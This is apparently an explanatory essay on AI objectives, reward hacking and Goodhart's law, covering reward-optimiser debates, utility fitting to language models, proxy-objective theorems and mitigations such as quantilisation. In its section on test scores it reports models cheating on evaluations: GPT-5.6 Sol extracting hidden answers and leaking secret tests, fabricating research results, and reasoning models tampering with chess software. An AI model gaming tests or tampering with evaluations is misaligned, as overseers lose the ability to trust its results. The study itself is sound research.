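| Pass the tests | Correct program | May leave the bug | Leaves the record alone |
| Maximise recorded reward | Correct program | May leave the bug | Edits the record |
| Gain influence after training | Correct program | Whatever keeps people's trust | Whatever keeps people's trust |

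The training record gives no reason to choose between the rows, and more examples of the same kind wouldn't help. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, part of a 2025–26 debate about explaining AI motives by what training selects, also argues that near-identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes once people use the system.

### Does reward become the aim?

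Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that training of this kind mostly won't produce the third goal in the table. By his definition, a "reward optimizer" reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. If the task is eating pizza, it would take the reward and skip the pizza. He limits the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which include PPO, a standard algorithm for fine-tuning language models. In its simplest form, such a method changes the parameters θ after each action by

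change in θ = η · r · ∇ ln π(a | h)

The gradient ∇ ln π(a | h) is the direction that makes action a more likely after history h, and η is a small step size. The reward r only sets how far the parameters move. Reward strengthens whatever computation led to the action, and the network need not represent r. If the coding model never edits its reward record during training, no update reinforces doing so. AIXI differs because its equation contains r, and it searches for actions that make r large.

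The opposing case starts from the same mechanism. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes as a general principle that we should expect AI systems to have the motivations that lead to behaviour that gets those motivations selected. Its *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that needs no unnecessary instrumental reasoning. A model that meets thousands of different tasks could learn a separate aim for each, or it could learn to work out what earns reward and do that, which helps on every task. The same reasoning supports related goals, such as the influence-seeking in the table's last row.

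Turner's point about untried actions is sound, but a model could still acquire the general habit from harmless tasks and later apply it to a reward record it had never touched. Fake programs don't settle the dispute either, since a model that stores the expected outputs might be aiming only to pass the tests. Much probably depends on how varied the training tasks are and how much the model can tell about their scoring. The selection argument also leaves out what happens when a model reflects on its own motives, as the argument's proponent acknowledges.

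### Utilities fitted to language models' choices

Since the training objective doesn't reveal a model's goal, researchers have tried to measure one from the model's choices. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500, such as "You receive a kayak" and a 10% fall in global poverty. The models had to reply "A" or "B". The researchers asked most questions ten times and also reversed the order of the options.

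They then fitted a utility to each outcome. Because a model may answer the same question differently each time, the utility is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ converts the scaled gap into a probability. If two means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the outcome with the higher mean about 84% of the time. If the fitted utilities closely predict choices that weren't used to fit them, that suggests one set of utilities describes the model's preferences well.

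The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model chose x over y, y over z and z over x. Random answers would produce cycles in 25% of triples. Larger models also gave a lottery a utility closer to the average utility of its outcomes, as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires. When answering open-ended questions, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

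For each kind of good, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve U(N) = a · ln N + b to the utility of N units, then used the curves to calculate how many units of one good were worth one unit of another. Some of the results were disturbing. GPT-4o's fitted utilities implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives, and that the model's own wellbeing was worth more than a middle-class American's. The logarithm makes these ratios sensitive to gaps between the curves. If two curves have the same a, a gap of 2.3a between them produces a tenfold exchange rate.

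A forced choice also can't show that a model's preferences are complete, because the model has no way to decline. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison of countries with GPT-4o on two rating scales. The model favoured some countries on a four-point scale without a neutral option, but chose "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale. Mazeika and colleagues had already found that models often express indifference by always answering "A" or always answering "B", which becomes a 50% choice when averaged over both orders. They had also noted that GPT-4o might deny such preferences if asked outright. The neutral answers could therefore reflect real indifference or a learned habit of giving the acceptable reply, but either way they make it hard to treat the exchange rates as a settled scale of values.

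In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether the preferences extend to new cases. They took 100 outcomes from the same study, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. On average, only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences met this condition. Within one family of models, the largest wasn't the most coherent, though reasoning before answering improved coherence at every size.

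| Model | Sequences that pass, without reasoning | With reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

A sequence fails the test if it has even one small dip, but a model that rejects all seven versions every time passes. Smooth rising curves fitted the results well, with an average R² of 0.93, so the models do respond to improvements and follow a utility function approximately, though not exactly.

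A utility function can predict a model's choices without affecting its work. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to seven models and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices correctly. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for a high-utility outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were capable of better work, since a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons. The stakes also had some effect, since the work got worse when the outcome was plainly harmful. The models may not have treated the promised funding as real, but the result still undermines the inference from a fitted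 utility to a goal that drives behaviour.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, which made the choice matter a little more. The models tended to choose shorter versions of tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, and avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles in their preferences, which supports Mazeika and colleagues on that measure. Wang and colleagues also argue that training objectives don't easily explain many of these preferences. For example, developers reward models for doing tedious work, and nothing obvious in training explains a dislike of tasks from the property business.

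These experiments concern a model's own choices. A value learner might instead use a language model to estimate what a person wants, but those estimates may also be inconsistent. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for numerical judgments about people's preferences for flights, apartments and hotels. No single utility function could reproduce the answers, so a value learner that relied on them would have to choose which ones to ignore.

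### A fixed cost and a learned critic

Some researchers would rather put the objective inside the machine, where it scores plans as the machine makes them. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, proposed such a design in his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. The machine has a learned model of the world, which predicts the states s that a sequence of actions would lead to. A cost module gives each state

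C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

and the machine looks for the actions with the lowest total cost. IC is the intrinsic cost, which measures immediate discomfort, much as pain and hunger do in animals. The designers write it and learning can't change it. TC is the trainable critic, which learns from experience to predict the intrinsic cost of what comes later.

The critic lets the machine plan a short way ahead while still accounting for what happens later. In this invented example, the medical machine plans two weeks ahead and applies the critic once, at the end of that period.

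| Plan | Intrinsic cost, week 1 | Intrinsic cost, week 2 | Critic's forecast | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mild drug | 2 | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| Strong drug | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8 |

Without the critic, the mild drug would win by 4 to 7. U corresponds to the negative of the intrinsic cost, summed over the future. The critic only estimates part of that sum, so a bad critic makes the machine worse at pursuing its goal but doesn't give it a new one.

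Turner's argument doesn't rule out wireheading in this design, because the machine searches directly for states with a low cost. The machine's behavior therefore depends on what IC measures. IC's formula is fixed, but its input is the machine's learned description of the world. If further learning changes what part of that description represents, the same formula will measure something else, which is a new form of de Blanc's ontological crisis.

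### Expected free energy

Active inference, a theory of brains and behaviour that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, also has an agent choose the policy with the lowest cost. The cost is called expected free energy:

G(π) = −E[log₂ P*(o)] − (expected information gain)

P*(o) is a probability distribution over observations that encodes the agent's preferences. The agent acts to bring about the observations to which P* assigns high probability. The information gain is the number of bits the agent expects to learn about the hidden state of the world.

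Suppose the machine doesn't know which of two equally likely infections a patient has. A blood test would show which one, but it hurts. Suppose also that P* gives "comfortable" a probability of 0.8 and "in pain" a probability of 0.2, so the losses for these two observations are 0.32 and 2.32 bits.

| Plan | Chance of comfort | Cost from preferences | Information gain | G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
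| No test | 0.9 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.52 |
| Blood test | 0.6 | 1.12 | 1 | 0.12 |

The machine orders the test. If it were already 90% sure of the infection, the test would yield only 0.47 bits, G would be 0.65, and the machine would leave the patient alone. AIXI would also give up some reward for information, but only if the information could improve a later decision. This machine would run the test even if the result couldn't change the patient's treatment.

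The logarithm of P* serves as U, and a designer who already has a utility function can make P*(o) proportional to 2^U(o). But the information gain depends on the agent's beliefs as well as on what happens, so minimising G differs from maximising expected utility. Suppose P* gives "recovered" a probability of 0.8, and an accurate note will reveal whether the patient has recovered. A plan that cures everyone has a G of 0.32 bits. A plan that cures 80% of patients has an average −log₂ P*(o) of 0.72 bits, but the expected information gain is also 0.72 bits, so its G is 0 and the machine chooses it. Raising the preferred probability to 0.999 makes the problem much smaller, but the machine would still choose to cure 99.9% of patients rather than all of them.

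## What goes wrong when an imperfect objective is maximised

The designers of trained systems want working software and people who are better off. A computer can't evaluate these directly, so the designers have the machine maximise a substitute function that a computer can evaluate, such as test results or a reward model's ratings.

Call the designers' utility function U and the substitute, or proxy objective, Ũ. The machine follows the policy

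π̃ = argmax over π of E[Ũ | π]

and the designers lose

loss = (max over π of E[U | π]) − E[U | π̃]

The loss is 0 if U and Ũ have the same best policy, even if they differ elsewhere. But the loss can be large even if U and Ũ agree in nearly every case. Suppose a hospital's software scores 1,000 treatment plans, and a typing error gives a deadly plan the highest score. A machine that picks the highest-scoring plan will pick the deadly one, even though the other 999 scores are correct.

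This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives its usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) collects examples. A boat in a racing game circled to collect power-ups instead of following the track. An evolved electronic circuit picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of producing its own. Universities rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective. In reinforcement learning, such failures are called reward hacking, which includes wireheading.

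### Ten units to divide

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies proxies that omit something the designers value. For example, a hospital might have 10 units of staff time to divide between treatment, x, and prevention, y. The designers' utility is U = √x + √y, so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. The hospital counts only treatments, so the proxy is x. The machine starts with most of the time on prevention and gradually moves time to treatment.

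| Treatment x (the proxy) | Prevention y | U = √x + √y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 7 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

For the first half of the optimisation, the proxy and U rise together, so anyone who checked the results then would conclude that the proxy worked. After that, every further gain in the proxy lowers U, so the hospital would be better off with a weaker optimiser that stopped halfway.

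In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's general model, the proxy depends on only some of the attributes of the world that people value. A physical constraint limits how much of everything can exist at once, and each attribute has a floor below which it can't fall. They prove that if the machine's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor. If one were above its floor, the machine could still convert a little of it into an attribute that the proxy includes.

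Time spent on prevention can't fall below 0, so the damage in the table stops at 3.16. Their main theorem gives the condition under which the damage has no such limit. However low a utility level is chosen, a machine that maximises an incomplete proxy will eventually take the world to that level or below, provided that the floor of some missing attribute is low enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy that increases with the attributes it includes. The condition is that, for every utility level u, the set of physically possible states with utility of at least u is compact. Roughly, a machine that keeps pushing the world in any one direction must eventually reach something impossible or bad.

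To illustrate the theorem, let y be the hospital's savings, which can go below zero if it borrows, and let x be its spending on treatment. Suppose x + y = 10 and U = −e^(−x) − e^(−y). An even split gives a utility of about −0.01. If the hospital can borrow 5, the machine spends 15 and utility falls to about −148. If it can borrow 10, utility falls to about −22,000. If instead U = x + y, the condition fails and the machine does no harm, because a unit of treatment always makes up for a lost unit of savings.

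Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under some technical assumptions, the condition holds when each further unit of an attribute adds less value for people relative to the resources it takes. This is true of many things people value. It is more doubtful that attributes always compete. Healthy nurses treat more patients, so a machine whose objective counts only treatments has a reason to look after the nurses, but only until it finds a way to treat patients with fewer resources.

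They also simulated a system that recommends content, with four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's wellbeing. They tried every pair of attributes as the proxy, and with each pair the users and owners together eventually ended up worse off than at the start. As a remedy, they propose that people regularly update the proxy to cover whatever currently matters most, which can guarantee improvement for as long as some attributes matter more than others. In the table, people would stop rewarding treatment at 5 units. The guarantee requires a machine that wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and accepts corrections to its objective.

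A proxy can also go wrong by including something extra. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses proxies that reward the goal but also give a small reward for a step towards it. Suppose a machine can use a full stock of medicine to stop an epidemic, for a reward of 100, but then needs 99 weeks to rebuild the stock. Stopping epidemics earns about 1 per week on average. If the designers add a reward of 5 for each week with a full stock, the machine can earn more, 5 per week, by never using the medicine.

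### Proxies that never mislead

Skalse and colleagues ask which proxies would be safe no matter how they are optimised. They call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise its expected return while lowering the true expected return. Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen.

| True value of each room | Value in the proxy | Where the proxy misleads |
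| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | Nowhere |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | It puts the attic above the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | Nowhere |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | It puts the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen |

So it is sometimes safe to leave out a room or ignore small differences, but not if the robot can act at random. The proxy in the first row, for example, ignores the kitchen. If the robot always cleans the attic and nothing else, the proxy and the true value are both 1. If it cleans the attic 90% of the time and the kitchen every time, the proxy falls to 0.9 while the true value rises to 1.9.

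A policy's expected return is a sum of rewards, weighted by how often the policy takes each action in each state. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the machine can adjust those frequencies slightly in any direction, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats every policy as equally good. The result still holds if we consider only nearly optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones.

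For a finite list of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues' theorem states that a useful unhackable proxy always exists, as long as the policies don't all behave identically. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that this condition is too weak. With just two policies, for example, a proxy that prefers one of them must either agree with the true reward or reverse it. The corrected theorem requires that the policies' action frequencies don't all lie on one line. The 2026 paper also proves a similar impossibility result for machines that plan with an inaccurate model of the world, but there a finite list of policies brings no such guarantee.

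These results are less alarming than they may seem. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts any reversal, including ones that no training process would ever find. A machine that is learning to wash dishes, for example, is very unlikely to find a policy that solves climate change and leaves the dishes dirty. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) tolerates harmless reversals by defining reward hacking as occurring only when the optimised policy earns less true reward than a base policy, such as typical human driving. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than Skalse and colleagues'. It also comes closer to testing whether a machine does worse than whatever it replaces, which a buyer would want to know.

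### How far optimisation can go

Gao and colleagues measured how the true reward changes as optimisation against a learned proxy continues. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true, or "gold", reward. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers, then optimised a GPT-3-era language model against these smaller models.

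They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the new policy and the original one. The gold reward followed these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

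α measures how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers. The gain is back to zero at d = 5, but that would take about 200 billion answers. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the original policy, because each update starts where the last one ended.

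The researchers fitted the best-of-n curve with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data raised the gold reward, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but didn't over-optimise more. A penalty on KL divergence brought no measurable benefit over stopping training early, although the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings.

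These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, but later work has found similar patterns with newer methods, some of which train the language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve also fits these direct methods, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality. One suspected cause of the over-optimisation was that models learn to write longer answers because judges prefer them. Correcting for length didn't eliminate the problem and may have made it worse.

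In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the limit depends on the amount of preference data. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL divergence the designers allow, the gain in true reward grows roughly in proportion to

√(min(log M, K))

Once K exceeds log M, the M comparisons contain too little information to support further improvement, and continuing risks over-optimisation. Designers should therefore let K grow in step with log M. Extra data brings small returns, since going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M and so raises the achievable gain by only 41%.

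Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. Their theory assumes that the true rewards of different answers are independent and follow a bell curve. In the experiments, the "true" reward came from the gold model instead of people.

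### Why rare, large errors matter most

Whether optimisation helps depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. Write

Ũ = U + error

If U and the error are independent and both follow bell curves, Gao and colleagues show that a fixed share of any gain in the proxy is real:

real share = variance of U / (variance of U + variance of the error)

Suppose U and the proxy's error are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 4 and 1. An answer that scores 10 points above average on the proxy is then on average 8 points above average on U, and further optimisation always raises U on average. Since the gold reward in the experiments eventually fell, the errors of real reward models can't satisfy these assumptions.

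The tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer, also determines whether a penalty on KL divergence helps. Suppose a machine searches for answers with an error of at least x, gives one of them in a fraction 10/x of cases, and otherwise behaves like the reference model. This can raise its average proxy score by at least 10 without improving U. The table shows the KL divergence this requires, in natural-log units, when the reference model's probability of producing an error above x is 1/x² (a heavy tail) and when it is e^(−x) (a thin tail).

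| Error x | How often the machine uses it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, thin tail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Always | 4.6 | 10 |
| 100 | 1 time in 10 | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 time in 100 | 0.08 | 9.9 |

With a thin tail, seeking larger errors barely reduces the divergence, because they are so rare under the reference model that using them at all requires a large change from it. A penalty weight β above 1 is then enough to stop the machine from gaining by seeking ever larger errors. With a heavy tail, the divergence shrinks towards zero as x grows, so no value of β is high enough. The machine can reach an arbitrarily high score while staying almost identical to the reference model, and U doesn't improve.

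A real reward model has a maximum score, so the divergence never reaches zero. But a limit on the score helps only if it is close to the scores of ordinary good answers. With a maximum error of 1,000, the machine in the table still gains its 10 points at a divergence of 0.08. Scoring answers 1 for passing a test and 0 for failing avoids heavy tails, but it still rewards fake solutions that pass.

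### Does this call for a limit on optimisation?

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier and colleagues use the behaviour of these tails to argue for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. They rely on theorems by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka about the options with the highest proxy scores. If U has a heavier tail than the error, these options are good, and optimisation remains useful. As the error's tail gets heavier, the link between the proxy and U weakens until further optimisation achieves nothing. If it is heavier still, U falls as the proxy rises, in some cases without limit. Maier and colleagues call this last case the strong Goodhart regime.

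The argument then runs as follows.

1. Nobody can write down everything people want, so every objective contains some error.
2. Nobody can measure the tail of that error, because that would require knowing U.
3. The error can grow in any of the many respects that the objective leaves out, so the strong regime is a plausible default.
4. A capable agent with almost any goal benefits from staying in operation, gaining resources and avoiding correction, so past the breaking point people could permanently lose control of it.
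5. Nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, so developers need a limit that keeps them well short of it.

The limit might consist of stopping training early or restricting the size of the model.

Step 3 is the weakest. Not knowing how heavy a tail is gives no reason to think it is heavy, and Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover only specific families of distributions. A proxy that omits many things might produce large errors, but the value people get from an unusually good result might also be heavy-tailed. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives step 3 some support, though it too relies on a theoretical model. According to Aouad and colleagues, it studies an agent that selects from a very large set of outcomes and finds that the result is catastrophic with high probability.

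As step 5 says, nobody can find the breaking point by looking at the objective alone. Gao and colleagues could see theirs because they had the gold reward to compare with. Developers of real systems can similarly have people check the results regularly, and stop optimising when the results get worse. This works for ordinary declines in quality, but it fails in the cases that matter most for a superintelligence, where people can't judge the results or the first bad one is irreversible.

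Maier and colleagues recommend a safety margin but offer no way to calculate it. Their argument supports caution, but nobody can work out where to limit optimisation without knowing where the breaking point is.

### A test score that depends on what counts as cheating

The gap between a measure and what it stands for already complicates evaluating AI systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) tried to estimate this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software.

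METR counts a model as cheating if it raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden methods. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimates differed greatly depending on how it scored the same attempts.

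| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Attempt left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement, partly because of the cheating and partly because high estimates depend on very few results. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

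In its documentation for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" (quoted in Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*). Maier and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers told earlier reasoning models to beat a chess program. Models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 often tampered with the game's software once they had concluded that their opponent was too strong to beat fairly.

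The evaluation shows that a capable model will sometimes pass a test without doing the task, but not why. Training on similar tests might have reinforced a general habit of passing them by any means, but METR notes that the wording of the instructions may also affect how often models cheat.

METR finds it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. It adds that a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection. If developers train models until the detected cheating stops, the absence of detected cheating becomes a proxy too. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

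### Formulas meant to limit the damage

If designers can't remove the error from Ũ, they can change what the machine does with it. The simplest change is satisficing, a term the economist Herbert Simon introduced in the 1950s. The machine accepts any policy that is good enough:

choose any π with E[Ũ | π] ≥ t

Satisficing guarantees only a proxy score of at least t. In the hospital example, a target of 7 units of treatment allows the machine to stop at (7, 3), where U is 4.38, but also at (10, 0), where U is 3.16, or at (7, 0) with 3 units wasted, where U is 2.65. Satisficing doesn't exclude the policy that maximises the proxy, since that policy always passes the test. If the utility is capped instead, so that anything above 7 counts as 7, a machine that is 99.9% sure of reaching the target can still gain by becoming 99.99% sure, and it may take extreme measures to do so.

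Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, specifies how the machine should choose. The designers supply a base policy that they consider fairly safe, such as a model of how people would act. The machine ranks the base policy's possible plans by Ũ, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random, in proportion to the base policy's probabilities. Restricting the choice to a fraction q multiplies the probability of any plan by at most 1/q, so for any cost that is never negative,

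E[cost | quantiliser] ≤ (1/q) · E[cost | base policy]

With q = 0.01, the expected cost is at most 100 times that of the base policy. If people following the base policy would cause a disaster once in 10 million plans, the quantiliser causes one at most once in 100,000. The designers don't need to know what the disaster is or how to recognise it. Best-of-100 sampling has the same guarantee, because a plan can be chosen only if it is among the 100 samples. A limit on KL divergence doesn't provide this guarantee. In the heavy-tail example, a divergence of only 0.08 was enough to make a one-in-a-million answer 10,000 times as likely.

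The guarantee is of little use if the base policy often does harm. Suppose the base policy picks the hospital's treatment time at random between 0 and 10. On average this falls short of the best possible U by 0.26. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 always puts more than 9.9 units into treatment and falls short by about 1.1. This is far below the guaranteed maximum of 26 but still a bad result. Splitting a plan into steps weakens the guarantee further. If the machine quantilises each of ten steps separately, a harmful sequence of ten unusual steps can become 100¹⁰ times as likely. A quantiliser also can't do much that the base policy would almost never do, and people presumably want a superintelligence for such things.

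Impact penalties leave the maximisation in place but charge the machine for changing the world:

maximise R − λ · penalty

R is the reward, the penalty measures how much the machine has changed, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine doesn't change any attribute missing from the proxy, and the proxy otherwise matches U, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in U. It is hard to make the machine do this. Suppose the hospital starts at (5, 5) and the penalty is the change in prevention. Moving one unit to treatment gains 1 and loses λ to the penalty. If λ is above 1, the machine leaves prevention alone, but if λ is 0.9, it moves everything to treatment and ends at (10, 0).

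This penalty is also defined in terms of prevention, which the designers had forgotten. Penalising any change to the world avoids the need for a list, but somebody must still decide how to measure change and what to compare it with. One proposal that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite compares the world with how it would probably have been if the machine had never existed. By that standard, a patient's survival counts as an impact if the machine caused it, and so does everything the patient later does. The machine can still cause harmful side effects if λ is low, and it does nothing if λ is high.

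Worst-case maximisation deals with uncertainty about U itself. The designers list a set S of candidate utility functions, and the machine chooses

argmax over π of (min over U in S of E[U | π])

If the right utility function is in S, the designers get at least the value the machine calculates. With the candidates x and y, the hospital's machine divides its time equally, because any other division scores lower on one of them. Equal division also maximises √x + √y, even though that function isn't in S. In a related method for training language models, researchers train several reward models and combine their scores pessimistically. Aouad and colleagues list this among the methods that can reduce over-optimisation.

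The result depends heavily on the list and on the scale of each candidate. If the designers measure prevention in smaller units, so that the candidates are x and 10y, the machine spends 9.1 units on treatment and 0.9 on prevention. If they add a third candidate, −x, which counts all treatment as harmful, the machine treats nobody. A long list reduces the risk of omitting the right utility function, but it is likely to include a candidate that rules out every useful action. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider an extreme case, in which the machine raises an incomplete proxy in the worst possible way, gaining almost nothing on the proxy while destroying something the proxy omits. The designers' best protection against this is to switch the machine off immediately.
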